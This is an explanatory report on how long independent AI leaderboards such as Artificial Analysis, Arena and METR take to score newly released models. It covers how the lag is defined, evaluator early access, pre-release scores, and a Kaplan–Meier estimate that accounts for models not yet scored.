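# How long independent leaderboards take to score new AI models

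## What the reporting lag is and who publishes independent scores

A company usually publishes its own test scores on the day it releases an AI model. Independent organisations also test the model and post their scores on leaderboards, which are public pages that rank models. These independent scores tend to come later, and the delay is called the reporting lag. It ranges from zero to many months, and some models never get an independent score. The leaderboards people use to follow AI progress are therefore seldom complete for the newest releases.

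Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on Wednesday 18 November 2026 in Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's own comparisons put Neon ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on most of the listed tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026). At least one independent score was available the same day. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Neon 61 points on its Intelligence Index, third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) noted a day later that Google itself had quoted this score.

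More results came in over the following week. By that Sunday, Neon had entered the rankings of Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. On 26 November, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported testing Neon on their own set of 206 professional tasks and called it an impressive improvement, but "still overrated".

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one whose capability at release is at or near the highest publicly known. A test suite, often called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which evaluators run on many models to compare them. Some suites combine smaller ones. The Intelligence Index, for example, combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One of the nine, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis uses a language model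 to check the answers. In another, FrontierCode 2.0, the score depends on whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's change to the code.

The Index's tests stay fixed only until the next version. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, three weeks before Neon, adding two tests and removing three. Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the firm counted it as the top open-weights model although its developer had not yet released the weights. The gap between the two was 12 points, whereas the firm had previously put the gap between the leading model and the top open-weights model at 3. Neon's score of 61 therefore means little without the version number.

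A leaderboard is a public page listing models' scores on one or more test suites. An independent evaluator is an organisation that tests a model and did not build it, and a self-reported score is one that the model's own developer publishes. (Neon's 61 stays an independent score even on Google's page, because Artificial Analysis ran the tests.)

Independence in this sense doesn't rule out working with AI companies. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses model access and tokens that AI companies provide. On 10 November, Artificial Analysis worked with Google DeepMind to launch a test that Google designed, and eight days later it included Neon's result on that test in its write-up. Neither arrangement shows that a score is wrong, but evaluators are often in regular contact with the companies whose models they test, and that contact considerably affects how early their scores appear.

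Independent scores give people an alternative to AI companies' claims about their own models. When the research group Epoch AI (2024) opened its benchmarking hub, it observed that people in the field often relied on such claims, and it offered standardised tests instead.

### Counting the days

For one model and one test suite, the reporting lag is

L = (date of the first independent score) − (date of public release),

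counted in days. Neon's lag is 0 on the Intelligence Index and 8 on GDPx, the suite that Kan and colleagues built. A model thus has no single lag, only one for each suite, and a claim that "the independent scores are in" needs to come with the name of a suite.

The reporting lag has to be measured from the day the general public can use a model, because companies often give chosen customers access first. The best evidence of when a score was published is a dated log. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* includes a changelog with an entry for each newly evaluated model, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a list of dated updates going back to March 2025.

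A lag of zero often means that the evaluator had the model before its release. Artificial Analysis received early access to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*. Artificial Analysis (2025) published its article on release day, 18 November 2025, and included evaluations dated the 17th. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR added the model to its log on 19 November, the day it came out.

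Still, a same-day score does not prove that the evaluator had early access to the model. Neon took about 21 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, so an evaluator running many tasks in parallel could in principle finish within hours of launch. In Neon's case, though, Google's use of the score makes early access the likelier explanation.

L is negative when an evaluator publishes a score before the model's public release. For example, if an evaluator publishes a score on 1 June for a model that only selected customers can use, and the public gets the model on 11 June, then L = −10. METR's stated policy rules this out, because METR publishes an estimate only once the model is public and it can stand behind the estimate.

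### Where leaderboards get their numbers

Leaderboards get their numbers in four ways, and who controls the timing is different in each.

Some evaluators, including METR, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, run every test themselves. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* dates its entry for Google's Gemini 4 Argon 30 September 2026, the day the model was released. Epoch AI runs its own tests for part of its hub. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and reports the average score. When its result differs from the developer's, Epoch suspects different test settings. This part of the hub lists only models that Epoch can run, which excludes models that companies keep for internal use.

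The evaluator decides when to start testing and when to publish, but the developer decides when the evaluator first gets access to the model. Developers have some reason to give access early, because a good outside score on launch day is useful publicity. In a June 2026 talk, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a co-founder of Artificial Analysis mentioned that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited the firm's results around recent launches. A bad score is presumably less welcome, which gives developers a motive to choose who gets in early, though the talk is no evidence that any of them does.

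Arena scores models by public vote. Users compare answers without knowing which model wrote which and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into an Elo rating, which rises when a model wins and falls when it loses. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weekly rankings, explains that a new model has to collect enough votes before it enters the list. How soon a model gets a score therefore depends on how many people vote and on the threshold that Arena sets. Neon first appeared in the list for 16 to 22 November, in third place with 1,513 points. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google had released six days before Neon, first appeared in the same list.

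An early score from one kind of leaderboard is a poor substitute for a later score from another. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Intelligence Index but placed only seventh in coding on Arena. The Index measures success on set tasks, while Arena measures what people prefer, so there is no reason to expect their rankings to agree.

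Other leaderboards depend on submissions. SWE-bench, a suite in which models repair real faults reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, built its public rankings largely this way. A team runs the tests with its own scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step through a task) and sends the results to the maintainers, who check and post them. The timing therefore depends first on the submitter and then on the maintainers. If no team runs the newest model, it has no score, even though the maintainers haven't delayed anything. The submitter may also be the model's developer, in which case the score is self-reported even though it appears on a third-party leaderboard. Epoch runs one version of the suite, SWE-bench Verified, itself, so readers can find both submitted results and Epoch's own results on closely related tasks.

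Finally, a page can collect results that others have published, as the external part of Epoch's hub does. Epoch relies on each benchmark's creators to verify the results people submit to them. For example, it takes the figures for its *METR Time Horizons* page directly from METR. Collecting results this way can only lengthen the original publisher's lag. If METR's lag for a model is L days and Epoch copies the figure d days later, readers of Epoch's page wait L + d days. Epoch uses outside sources partly for suites that would be too expensive to run itself, so the extra wait affects some of the most expensive tests.

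### From release to published score

An evaluator that runs its own tests goes through five stages:

1. Access: the evaluator gets the model, either early from the developer or on release day like everyone else.
2. Set-up: staff connect the model to a scaffold and find settings under which it works properly.
3. Runs: the model attempts the tasks, often several times each.
4. Checks: staff look for broken tasks, cheating and attempts that ran out of budget.
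5. Publication: the score goes on the leaderboard with a date.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that access begins h days before the public release, and that set-up, runs, checks and publication take s, r, c and p days, one after another. Then

L = s + r + c + p − h.

METR puts its own process at one to two weeks at the least. An evaluator that needs 14 days and gets the model on release day has a lag of 14, and to publish on release day it would need the model two weeks ahead. There are two ways to shorten a lag, then: work faster, or start sooner. Only the first is wholly in the evaluator's hands. (If access comes after the release, h is negative and the lag grows accordingly.)

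An evaluator first has to decide that a model is worth testing. METR warns that it "may skip certain releases entirely", and for a skipped model L has no known value, only a lower bound that increases by one each day.

### Time horizons and the ECI

Two measures come up constantly in discussions of AI progress, and neither is an ordinary percentage score.

METR's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes.

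*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. Models have since outgrown the tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update in November with tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. It is easy to read too much into the hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes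 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single capability score, calculated by fitting a statistical model to results on many benchmarks. The fit also estimates how hard each benchmark is, so the ECI can place two AI models on the same scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from 59 benchmarks. It runs 13 itself, takes 32 from external leaderboards and uses developers' own figures for the other 14, most of which are older tests. A new model has no ECI until it has at least four usable scores. METR's time horizons are among the external inputs, so a delay at METR can also delay a model's ECI.

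### Who needs the scores early

Delays affect forecasters most directly. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its log, with an estimate of roughly 12 hours and a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative. If the score had taken until summer, the forecast would have gone unrevised for months longer. Studies of trends also depend on timely scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the ECI as one of its four measures of whether progress has sped up.

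Governments and safety teams can't wait as long for scores, because they may have to judge a model's dangers before or while people use it. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its early evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was part of a risk assessment.

Buyers have less at stake, but they can face exact deadlines. When Neon came out, Google was selling Neon's sibling model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at half price until 30 November, so Neon's tokens cost 50% more than Carbon's until then. A customer who waited for the GDPx results before choosing had four days left to use the discount.

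## How long the main leaderboards take

Artificial Analysis usually publishes a score for a major new model on the day the model comes out. Arena tends to follow within five days, and narrower suites can take from a week to about three months. These figures come from a small number of 2026 releases with dated records. There are far fewer records for ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, and no dated results turned up for the tests Epoch AI runs itself.

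The table gives the first dated score for six models. "Launch" is the day the company announced the model, which can be earlier than its public release. "By" marks the latest possible date. "Not found" means the date is missing, though the score may well exist. The Arena column shows the first of Arena's several boards to list the model. Scale is a data company whose leaderboards are called SEAL.

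| Model | Launch | Artificial Analysis | Arena | ARC Prize | Epoch's own runs | Scale | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | by 23 April | 23 April | 27 April | by 23 April | not found | not found | not found |
| Claude Fable 5 | by 9 June | 9 June | 10 June | declined to test | not found | by 26 June | not found |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, selected users only | 30 September | 30 September | not found | not found | not found | 30 September |
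| Kimi K3.1 Pro | by 23 October | by 27 October | 23 October | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by 17 November | 17 November | 18 November | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 22 November | not found | not found | not found | not found |

Most of the Artificial Analysis dates are the dates of its articles. The Arena dates come from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* and, for November, from Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which copies the changelog.

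Neon is the only one of the six models with a firm date for general release, so only its row gives true lags (0 days at Artificial Analysis and 4 at Arena). For the other models, the gap between two leaderboards can still be measured. That gap equals the second leaderboard's lag if the first one published on release day.

### One model, many lags

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, has the most dates on record. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis access before the public release, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published results on 9 June. Arena listed the model on five boards the next day.

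The other suites took longer. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), a daily newsletter that tracks leaderboard changes, listed Fable 5 on the coding suite SWE-Marathon on 17 June and showed it leading one of Scale's coding boards on 26 June. Google's Android Bench added the model on 8 July, according to Android Developers' *Changelog*.

Counting from 9 June, Artificial Analysis took 0 days to score Fable 5, Arena took 1, SWE-Marathon at most 8, Scale at most 17 and Android Bench 29. In mid-June, leaderboards therefore covered Fable 5's general ability well but barely covered its specialised coding work.

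The newsletter's dates show when Doroshenko's software first detected a score, so a listed score existed by that date but could be older. For example, the issue of 23 April listed 204 "new" models, including the version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

### Artificial Analysis and Arena side by side

Arena runs separate boards for different kinds of work. On the Text board, users vote on chat answers, and on the Code board they vote on websites and apps that the models build. The Agent board, which Arena opened on 4 June, uses signals from real working sessions, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to ask again.

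Artificial Analysis published articles on seven prominent releases between 21 September and 6 October. The next table shows how many days passed between each article and the model's first entry on three Arena boards.

| Model | Artificial Analysis article | Code | Text | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 1 | 3 | 3 |
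| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 1 | not found | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The Code board is strikingly regular here, and the other two boards have a median gap of three days. (GPT-6 Luna, which shared an article with GPT-6 Sol, took two days to reach the Code board.)

All seven releases reached the Code board within a day, but with so few releases, the true share could be as low as about two thirds. If a share p of all releases reach the board within a day, and releases are independent, the chance of seven in a row is p⁷, which stays above 5% as long as p is above about 0.65. These seven are not really independent, though, since they fall within just over two weeks and Artificial Analysis thought each of them worth an article. Less prominent models could wait much longer.

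Artificial Analysis published an article on Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April, and Arena's Code board added the model 14 days later. For Google's Gemma 4 models, the gap between the Artificial Analysis article and the Code board listing was 29 days.

Arena may have become faster since then. On 12 May it began counting votes from an experiment that turns a tenth of ordinary chat sessions into contests between two models, and it expected rankings to settle faster as a result. But the Text board is still sometimes slow. GPT-5.6 Sol entered the Code board on 10 July and the Text board three weeks later, on 31 July. The gap between the two boards was 17 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn and 10 days for Claude Fable 5.2.

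Even the log probably misses some additions. It records Neon only on the Agent board, but Neon also entered the weekly rankings. Those rankings are very unlikely to have come from the Agent board, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen joined that board on 12 November but didn't enter the rankings until the following week.

Artificial Analysis looks more consistent. It published on release day for Neon, and apparently also for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its article of 29 September described GPT-6.1 Sol as replacing GPT-6 Sol after seven days, which puts their releases on 22 and 29 September. A leaderboard can have little time to score a model before it is replaced. GPT-6 Sol reached the Text board four days before OpenAI replaced it.

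There are exceptions. In February, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* described the new Claude model as the leader only until Artificial Analysis finished testing OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Until then, the ranking depended partly on which model's tests had finished first.

An article's date can also be later than the first score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, five days before its article on the model. The model's score on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, was 33.2% in the earlier piece and 31% in the later one. Arena makes larger revisions. On 12 July, it recalculated Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from 1 July onward. The reporting lag covers only the time to the first score, and readers who want a settled score have to wait longer.

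### ARC Prize and Epoch's hub

Judging from the few dated cases, ARC Prize seems to score a new model either very quickly or not at all. Doroshenko recorded GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 on 23 April, the same day as Artificial Analysis's article on the model and four days before Arena listed it.

On launch day in September, OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 99.9% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. The page also quotes a tester who compares the model with "our" baseline for human efficiency. The tester is presumably ARC Prize, which would make this an outside result with no lag, though it was published through the developer.

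*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required the right to retain data sent to the model, and part of the test is secret. ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Claude Opus 5 came out the following month with no data retention, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the same publisher, already reported that it easily led ARC-AGI-3. An average lag for ARC Prize would hide the difference between the two models' waits, because it would leave out Fable 5.

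Epoch AI has made the most explicit promise about speed. In *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (February 2025), it said it could add results soon after a model's release and, "in many cases", on the same day. It gives priority to leading releases from the main AI companies, so the promise should hold best for the kind of model in the first table.

The table can't be used to test it, because the dates when Epoch's results went online are missing. The Epoch column is empty for that reason, so the blanks aren't evidence that Epoch was late. Anyone can download Epoch's results, so someone who saved a copy every day could measure the lag within a few months.

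The promise also covers only "many cases", so a handful of late scores would not break it. Epoch made it when the hub was much smaller. The hub had begun with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, two sets of questions that Epoch chose partly because they were convenient to run, and did not yet include FrontierMath. Epoch could publish same-day results on a short set of science questions and still take much longer on the harder tests, so any check of the promise should treat each benchmark separately.

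### Suites that take weeks

GPT-5.4's results give a rough idea of how long the narrower suites can take. OpenAI's name for one version of the model contains the date 5 March 2026, which is a reasonable stand-in for its release date. Twenty days later, on 25 March, Doroshenko reported that this version had taken first place on VisualToolBench, one of Scale's tests. The next day, The Aggregate Digest reported that it led SWE-rebench, a coding suite, with 62.81% of problems solved.

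GPT-5.4 took far longer to reach CLBench. On 24 May, 80 days after 5 March, The Aggregate Digest reported that it had replaced GPT-5.1 at the top. Until then, anyone relying on CLBench would have thought the best available model solved 23.7% of its tasks, when GPT-5.4 was already available and could solve 27.9%.

The same issue reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place on Evals for Every Language, a multilingual suite. When Gemini 4 Argon came out on 30 September, Artificial Analysis noted that Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its lighter Flash class. The last one was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it came out in February at the latest and took at least 12 weeks to appear on the multilingual suite.

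These cases are a biased sample because the newsletter highlights changes of leader, so a late score is easier to notice when it takes first place than when it lands in twentieth. They show that scores for leading models can take two or three months, but not how common such waits are.

Some suites add models in batches, so the wait depends partly on when a model is released. If a suite updates every T days, a model released at a random time waits T/2 days on average and at most T. Android Bench added models on 9 June and again on 8 July, 29 days apart. Fable 5 was released on 9 June but missed that day's batch, so it waited the full 29 days. A model released on 7 July could have been scored the next day with the same effort from the evaluator.

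### Scores before the public has the model

Only one leaderboard in the first table has a dated score for Gemini 4 Carbon, and it came very early. On 28 October, a day after the Intelligence Index moved to version 5, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the model in first place with 59 points. It also noted that Google was offering Carbon only to selected users. Levytam's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (2026) reports that these were at first people working in cyber defence.

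Carbon's lag on the Index is therefore negative, but its size is unknown because the date of general access is missing. The top entry on a widely read leaderboard was a model that most of the leaderboard's readers couldn't use, and other evaluators without access couldn't check its score.

Before Carbon, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Argon at 53 points on 30 September, during the same kind of restricted launch. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and promised wider access over the following days, so the ARC-AGI-3 score on its launch page also preceded general release. METR's policy of waiting until a model is public would have ruled out all three of these early scores.

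Argon joined Arena's Code, Text and Agent boards on 30 September, when Artificial Analysis still described it as unavailable to the public. This is harder to explain, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the global public. Argon may have qualified under another of Arena's rules, which lets a developer make a model available for direct chat on Arena at the time of release. If so, "generally available" can mean available on Arena, and a reader who wants to use the model elsewhere may still have to wait.

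### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so an evaluator can run it on its own machines without the developer's permission. This should make scoring faster. But the evaluator may have to find the hardware, and it may give a model from a smaller company lower priority.

April 2026 allows a fair comparison of open-weight and closed models, because two of each came out within about a week. Artificial Analysis covered Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, on 17 April, and Doroshenko recorded it leading Arena's Text and Code boards by 18 April. GPT-5.5, also closed, appeared on Arena four days after Artificial Analysis covered it. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 appeared on Artificial Analysis on 20 April and on Arena on 22 April. DeepSeek V4, also open-weight, reached Arena on 23 April, a day before the Artificial Analysis article. Doroshenko recorded results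 on MathArena, a suite of mathematics problems, for Kimi K2.6 by 23 April and for DeepSeek V4 Pro by 26 April.

So the leading open-weight models were scored at least as quickly as their closed rivals that month. This may not hold for smaller open-weight models, since Gemma 4 took 29 days to reach the Code board. With so few models, prominence explains the pattern at least as well as openness does.

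It is also unclear when to start counting for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight entry in the first table, because its developer, Moonshot AI, tends to offer a model online first and release the weights later. It did this with Kimi K3 in July, when Willison noted that the model was available through a website and a paid interface, with the weights promised by 27 July. K3.1 Pro was on Arena by 23 October and on the Intelligence Index by 27 October, before anyone could download it.

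K3.1 Pro's lag was zero or more if counted from the day people could first use it online, but negative if counted from the release of the weights. The first count suits customers who pay for access, and the second suits companies that want to run the model on their own computers. Those companies had scores before they had the model, but the scores were for the version Moonshot was serving, so the companies would still have to check that their own installations performed as well.

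## Calculating the lag when some models are never scored

Between early 2025 and May 2026, METR typically took about two weeks to publish a time horizon for a new model, with waits ranging from zero to 11 weeks. The two-week figure is a little too short because it leaves out models that were still waiting to be scored. A standard statistical method can include those models, but it doesn't measure what share of models METR ever scores.

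### The lags in METR's log

METR's time-horizon page lists 17 dated updates from 6 March 2025 to 8 May 2026, 15 of which add models. The table covers models released since the start of 2025 and gives the date each was added to the page and the date its developer released it to the public.

| Model | Public release | Added to the log | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 6 March 2025 | 45 |
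| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
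| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
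| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The median of the 18 lags is 14 days, and they range from −1 to 77 days. The mean is higher, at about 22 days, because a few long lags raise it. Very few lags were close to two weeks. Seven models had a score within a day of release, seven had none until more than three weeks after, and only four fell in between.

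The table omits some of the log's additions. The entry for 27 June 2025 covers DeepSeek-V3 and several unnamed Qwen models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024, just before the period begins. Its lag would be the longest in the log, at 183 days, or 95 if METR tested the revised version from March 2025. Claude Mythos Preview is also missing, because the public couldn't use it when METR added it on 8 May 2026.

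### Why the simple median is too short

METR's page also named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models that had no time horizon yet. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. By 8 May, the date of the newest log entry, those two models had been unscored for 22 and 15 days. Their final lags had to be longer than that by an unknown amount, so statisticians would call them censored observations.

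Leaving these models out biases the sample toward short lags. A model released in mid-April could get into the table only if METR scored it within about three weeks. If METR needed two months, the model would be missing, and the table would include only the April models that METR scored quickly.

The same calculation at an earlier date shows how large the error can get. On 1 February 2026, METR had scored 12 of the models in the table, with a median lag of 1 day and a maximum of 45. Gemini 3 Pro had been out for 75 days and GPT-5.2 for 52, but neither was counted because METR had not yet scored them. METR added both within the next three days. With them included, the median for the 14 models released in 2025 is 6 days and the maximum is 77.

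### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for such data in 1958. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so their survival times are only partly known. For leaderboards, the publication of a score takes the place of death, and "survival" means that a model is still unscored.

The method estimates S(t), the share of models still unscored t days after release:

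S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over every lag tᵢ up to and including t.

Here

- tᵢ is the i-th distinct lag, in days, at which METR published at least one score;
- dᵢ is the number of models that METR scored at exactly that lag;
- nᵢ is the number of models still under observation and unscored just before that lag;
- ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together.

Each term is the share of models still waiting at a given lag that were not scored at that lag. A censored model counts in nᵢ up to the last lag at which it was known to be unscored. If another model was scored at that same lag, the usual convention still includes the censored model in the count.

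The calculation starts with 21 models, the 18 in the table and the three unscored ones. No firm public release date turned up for Grok 4.3, so it gets the same 22 days as Opus 4.7. (Any other date gives the same median.)

| Lag tᵢ | Still waiting nᵢ | Scored dᵢ | 1 − dᵢ/nᵢ | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 21 | 1 | 20/21 | 0.952 |
| 0 | 20 | 3 | 17/20 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 14/17 | 0.667 |
| 11 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.619 |
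| 13 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.571 |
| 15 | 12 | 2 | 10/12 | 0.476 |
| 25 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.408 |
| 36 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.340 |
| 39 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.272 |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.204 |
| 55 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.068 |
| 77 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is GPT-5, whose score the log dates to the day before its release. One of 21 models has a score at that point, so S is 20/21, or 0.952. Three more models have scores on release day, so S falls to 20/21 × 17/20, or 0.810.

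Up to day 15, the estimate is simply the share of the 21 models still waiting for a score. Ten models remain after day 15, but GPT-5.5 drops out of the count then, and the other two censored models drop out at day 22. That leaves seven on day 25, when METR scored one of them. Multiplying 0.476 (10/21) by 6/7 gives 0.408, so an estimated 41% of models wait more than 25 days. Counting only the 18 scored models would give 33%.

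The median is the lag at which S(t) first falls below one half, which is 15 days. (If the curve sits at exactly one half for a while, the median is the midpoint of that stretch. With no censored models, this rule gives the ordinary median.)

### How much the correction changes

The correction raises the median lag for the whole log only from 14 days to 15, because just three of the 21 models were unscored and all three were recent. It matters more for long waits, where the time by which three quarters of models have a score rises from 39 days to 45.

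The correction is also larger for models released in 2026. METR had scored four of them by 8 May, with a simple median of 25.5 days. Including the three unscored models raises the median to 36. That estimate is fragile because by day 36 the calculation depends on two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is still far above the 6 days for 2025 releases, and anyone using the overall median of 15 to predict how soon METR would score a new model would probably have been too optimistic.

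Even the overall median is very uncertain. The usual standard error of S(t), called Greenwood's formula, is

SE(t) = S(t) × √( ∑ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)) ),

where ∑ adds up the terms for every lag up to t. A 95% confidence interval for the median contains the lags at which S(t) is within 1.96 standard errors of one half. Here it runs from about 1 day to 39. The formula also treats the models as independent, but METR often adds several at once, so the true uncertainty is likely larger. A one-day difference between two medians means little against an interval of more than five weeks.

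### Measuring the share ever scored

The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that a censored model has the same prospects as the models still waiting. Each of the 21 models starts with a weight of 1/21. When GPT-5.5 drops out at day 15, the calculation in effect divides its weight equally among the nine models that remain. Every model that stayed in the calculation beyond day 22 eventually got a score, so the method implies that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 will get one too, and it estimates the share still unscored after 77 days as zero.

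METR makes no such promise and warns that it may skip some releases. The three models may have scores by now, because Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements of public models on 20 November 2026. But if Opus 4.7 got its first score that day, its lag would be 218 days, nearly three times the maximum in the table.

Skipped models can change the result far more than the three recent ones did. METR introduced its list as "some recent models", so it may have left others out. Suppose an independent list of notable releases contained five more models that METR had never scored, all more than 77 days old. The Kaplan–Meier median would rise from 15 days to 36, and the curve would level off at 0.24 instead of falling to zero. A flat end suggests that some models may never get a score, though it could also mean that they need more time.

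It is clearer to report two numbers, the share of models ever scored and the lag among those that are. Let π be the share ever scored, and let F(t) be the share of those models that have a score within t days. Then the share of all releases with a score by day t is

π × F(t).

If METR eventually scores 80% of notable releases, and half of those have a score within 14 days, only 40% of all notable releases have one by then. With the lags in the first table, it would take 25 days for half of all notable releases to have a score. If METR eventually scores less than half of them, the share with a score never reaches half, however quickly METR scores the models it chooses.

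Estimating π requires a list of notable releases compiled without looking at METR's log. The list should include only models that have had a fair chance of being scored, for example those at least 90 days old, since the longest lag in the table is 77 days. The estimate should be dated, because METR can score an old model later.

METR's records can't provide that list. METR scored 18 of the 21 models, which would be 86%, but those 21 were included because METR had scored or mentioned them. The 26 AI systems that Fithian reanalysed can't provide it either, because they too are only models with results.

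A change of suite can also reduce coverage, because models scored on the old version may not be scored on the new one. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had scores on the old set, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

### Checking the dates in the log

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in the log twice, on 19 November 2025 and 3 February 2026, because the suite changed. In its 29 January comparison of the old and new suites, METR gave the model 173 minutes on the old one and left the new result blank, so the February entry is presumably the model's first score on the new suite.

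The model's lag is 0 days on the old suite and 76 on the new one, although METR had not yet announced the new suite for the first 71 of those days. The first table treats the time horizon as a single measure and uses the earlier date. Using the later date would raise the simple median from 14 days to 15. Scores can also differ considerably between the two versions. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the date of a model's first score is not always the date of the score displayed today.

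Some log entries don't add a model. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty used when fitting the curve behind each time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A program that counted every dated entry as a new score would wrongly include this correction.

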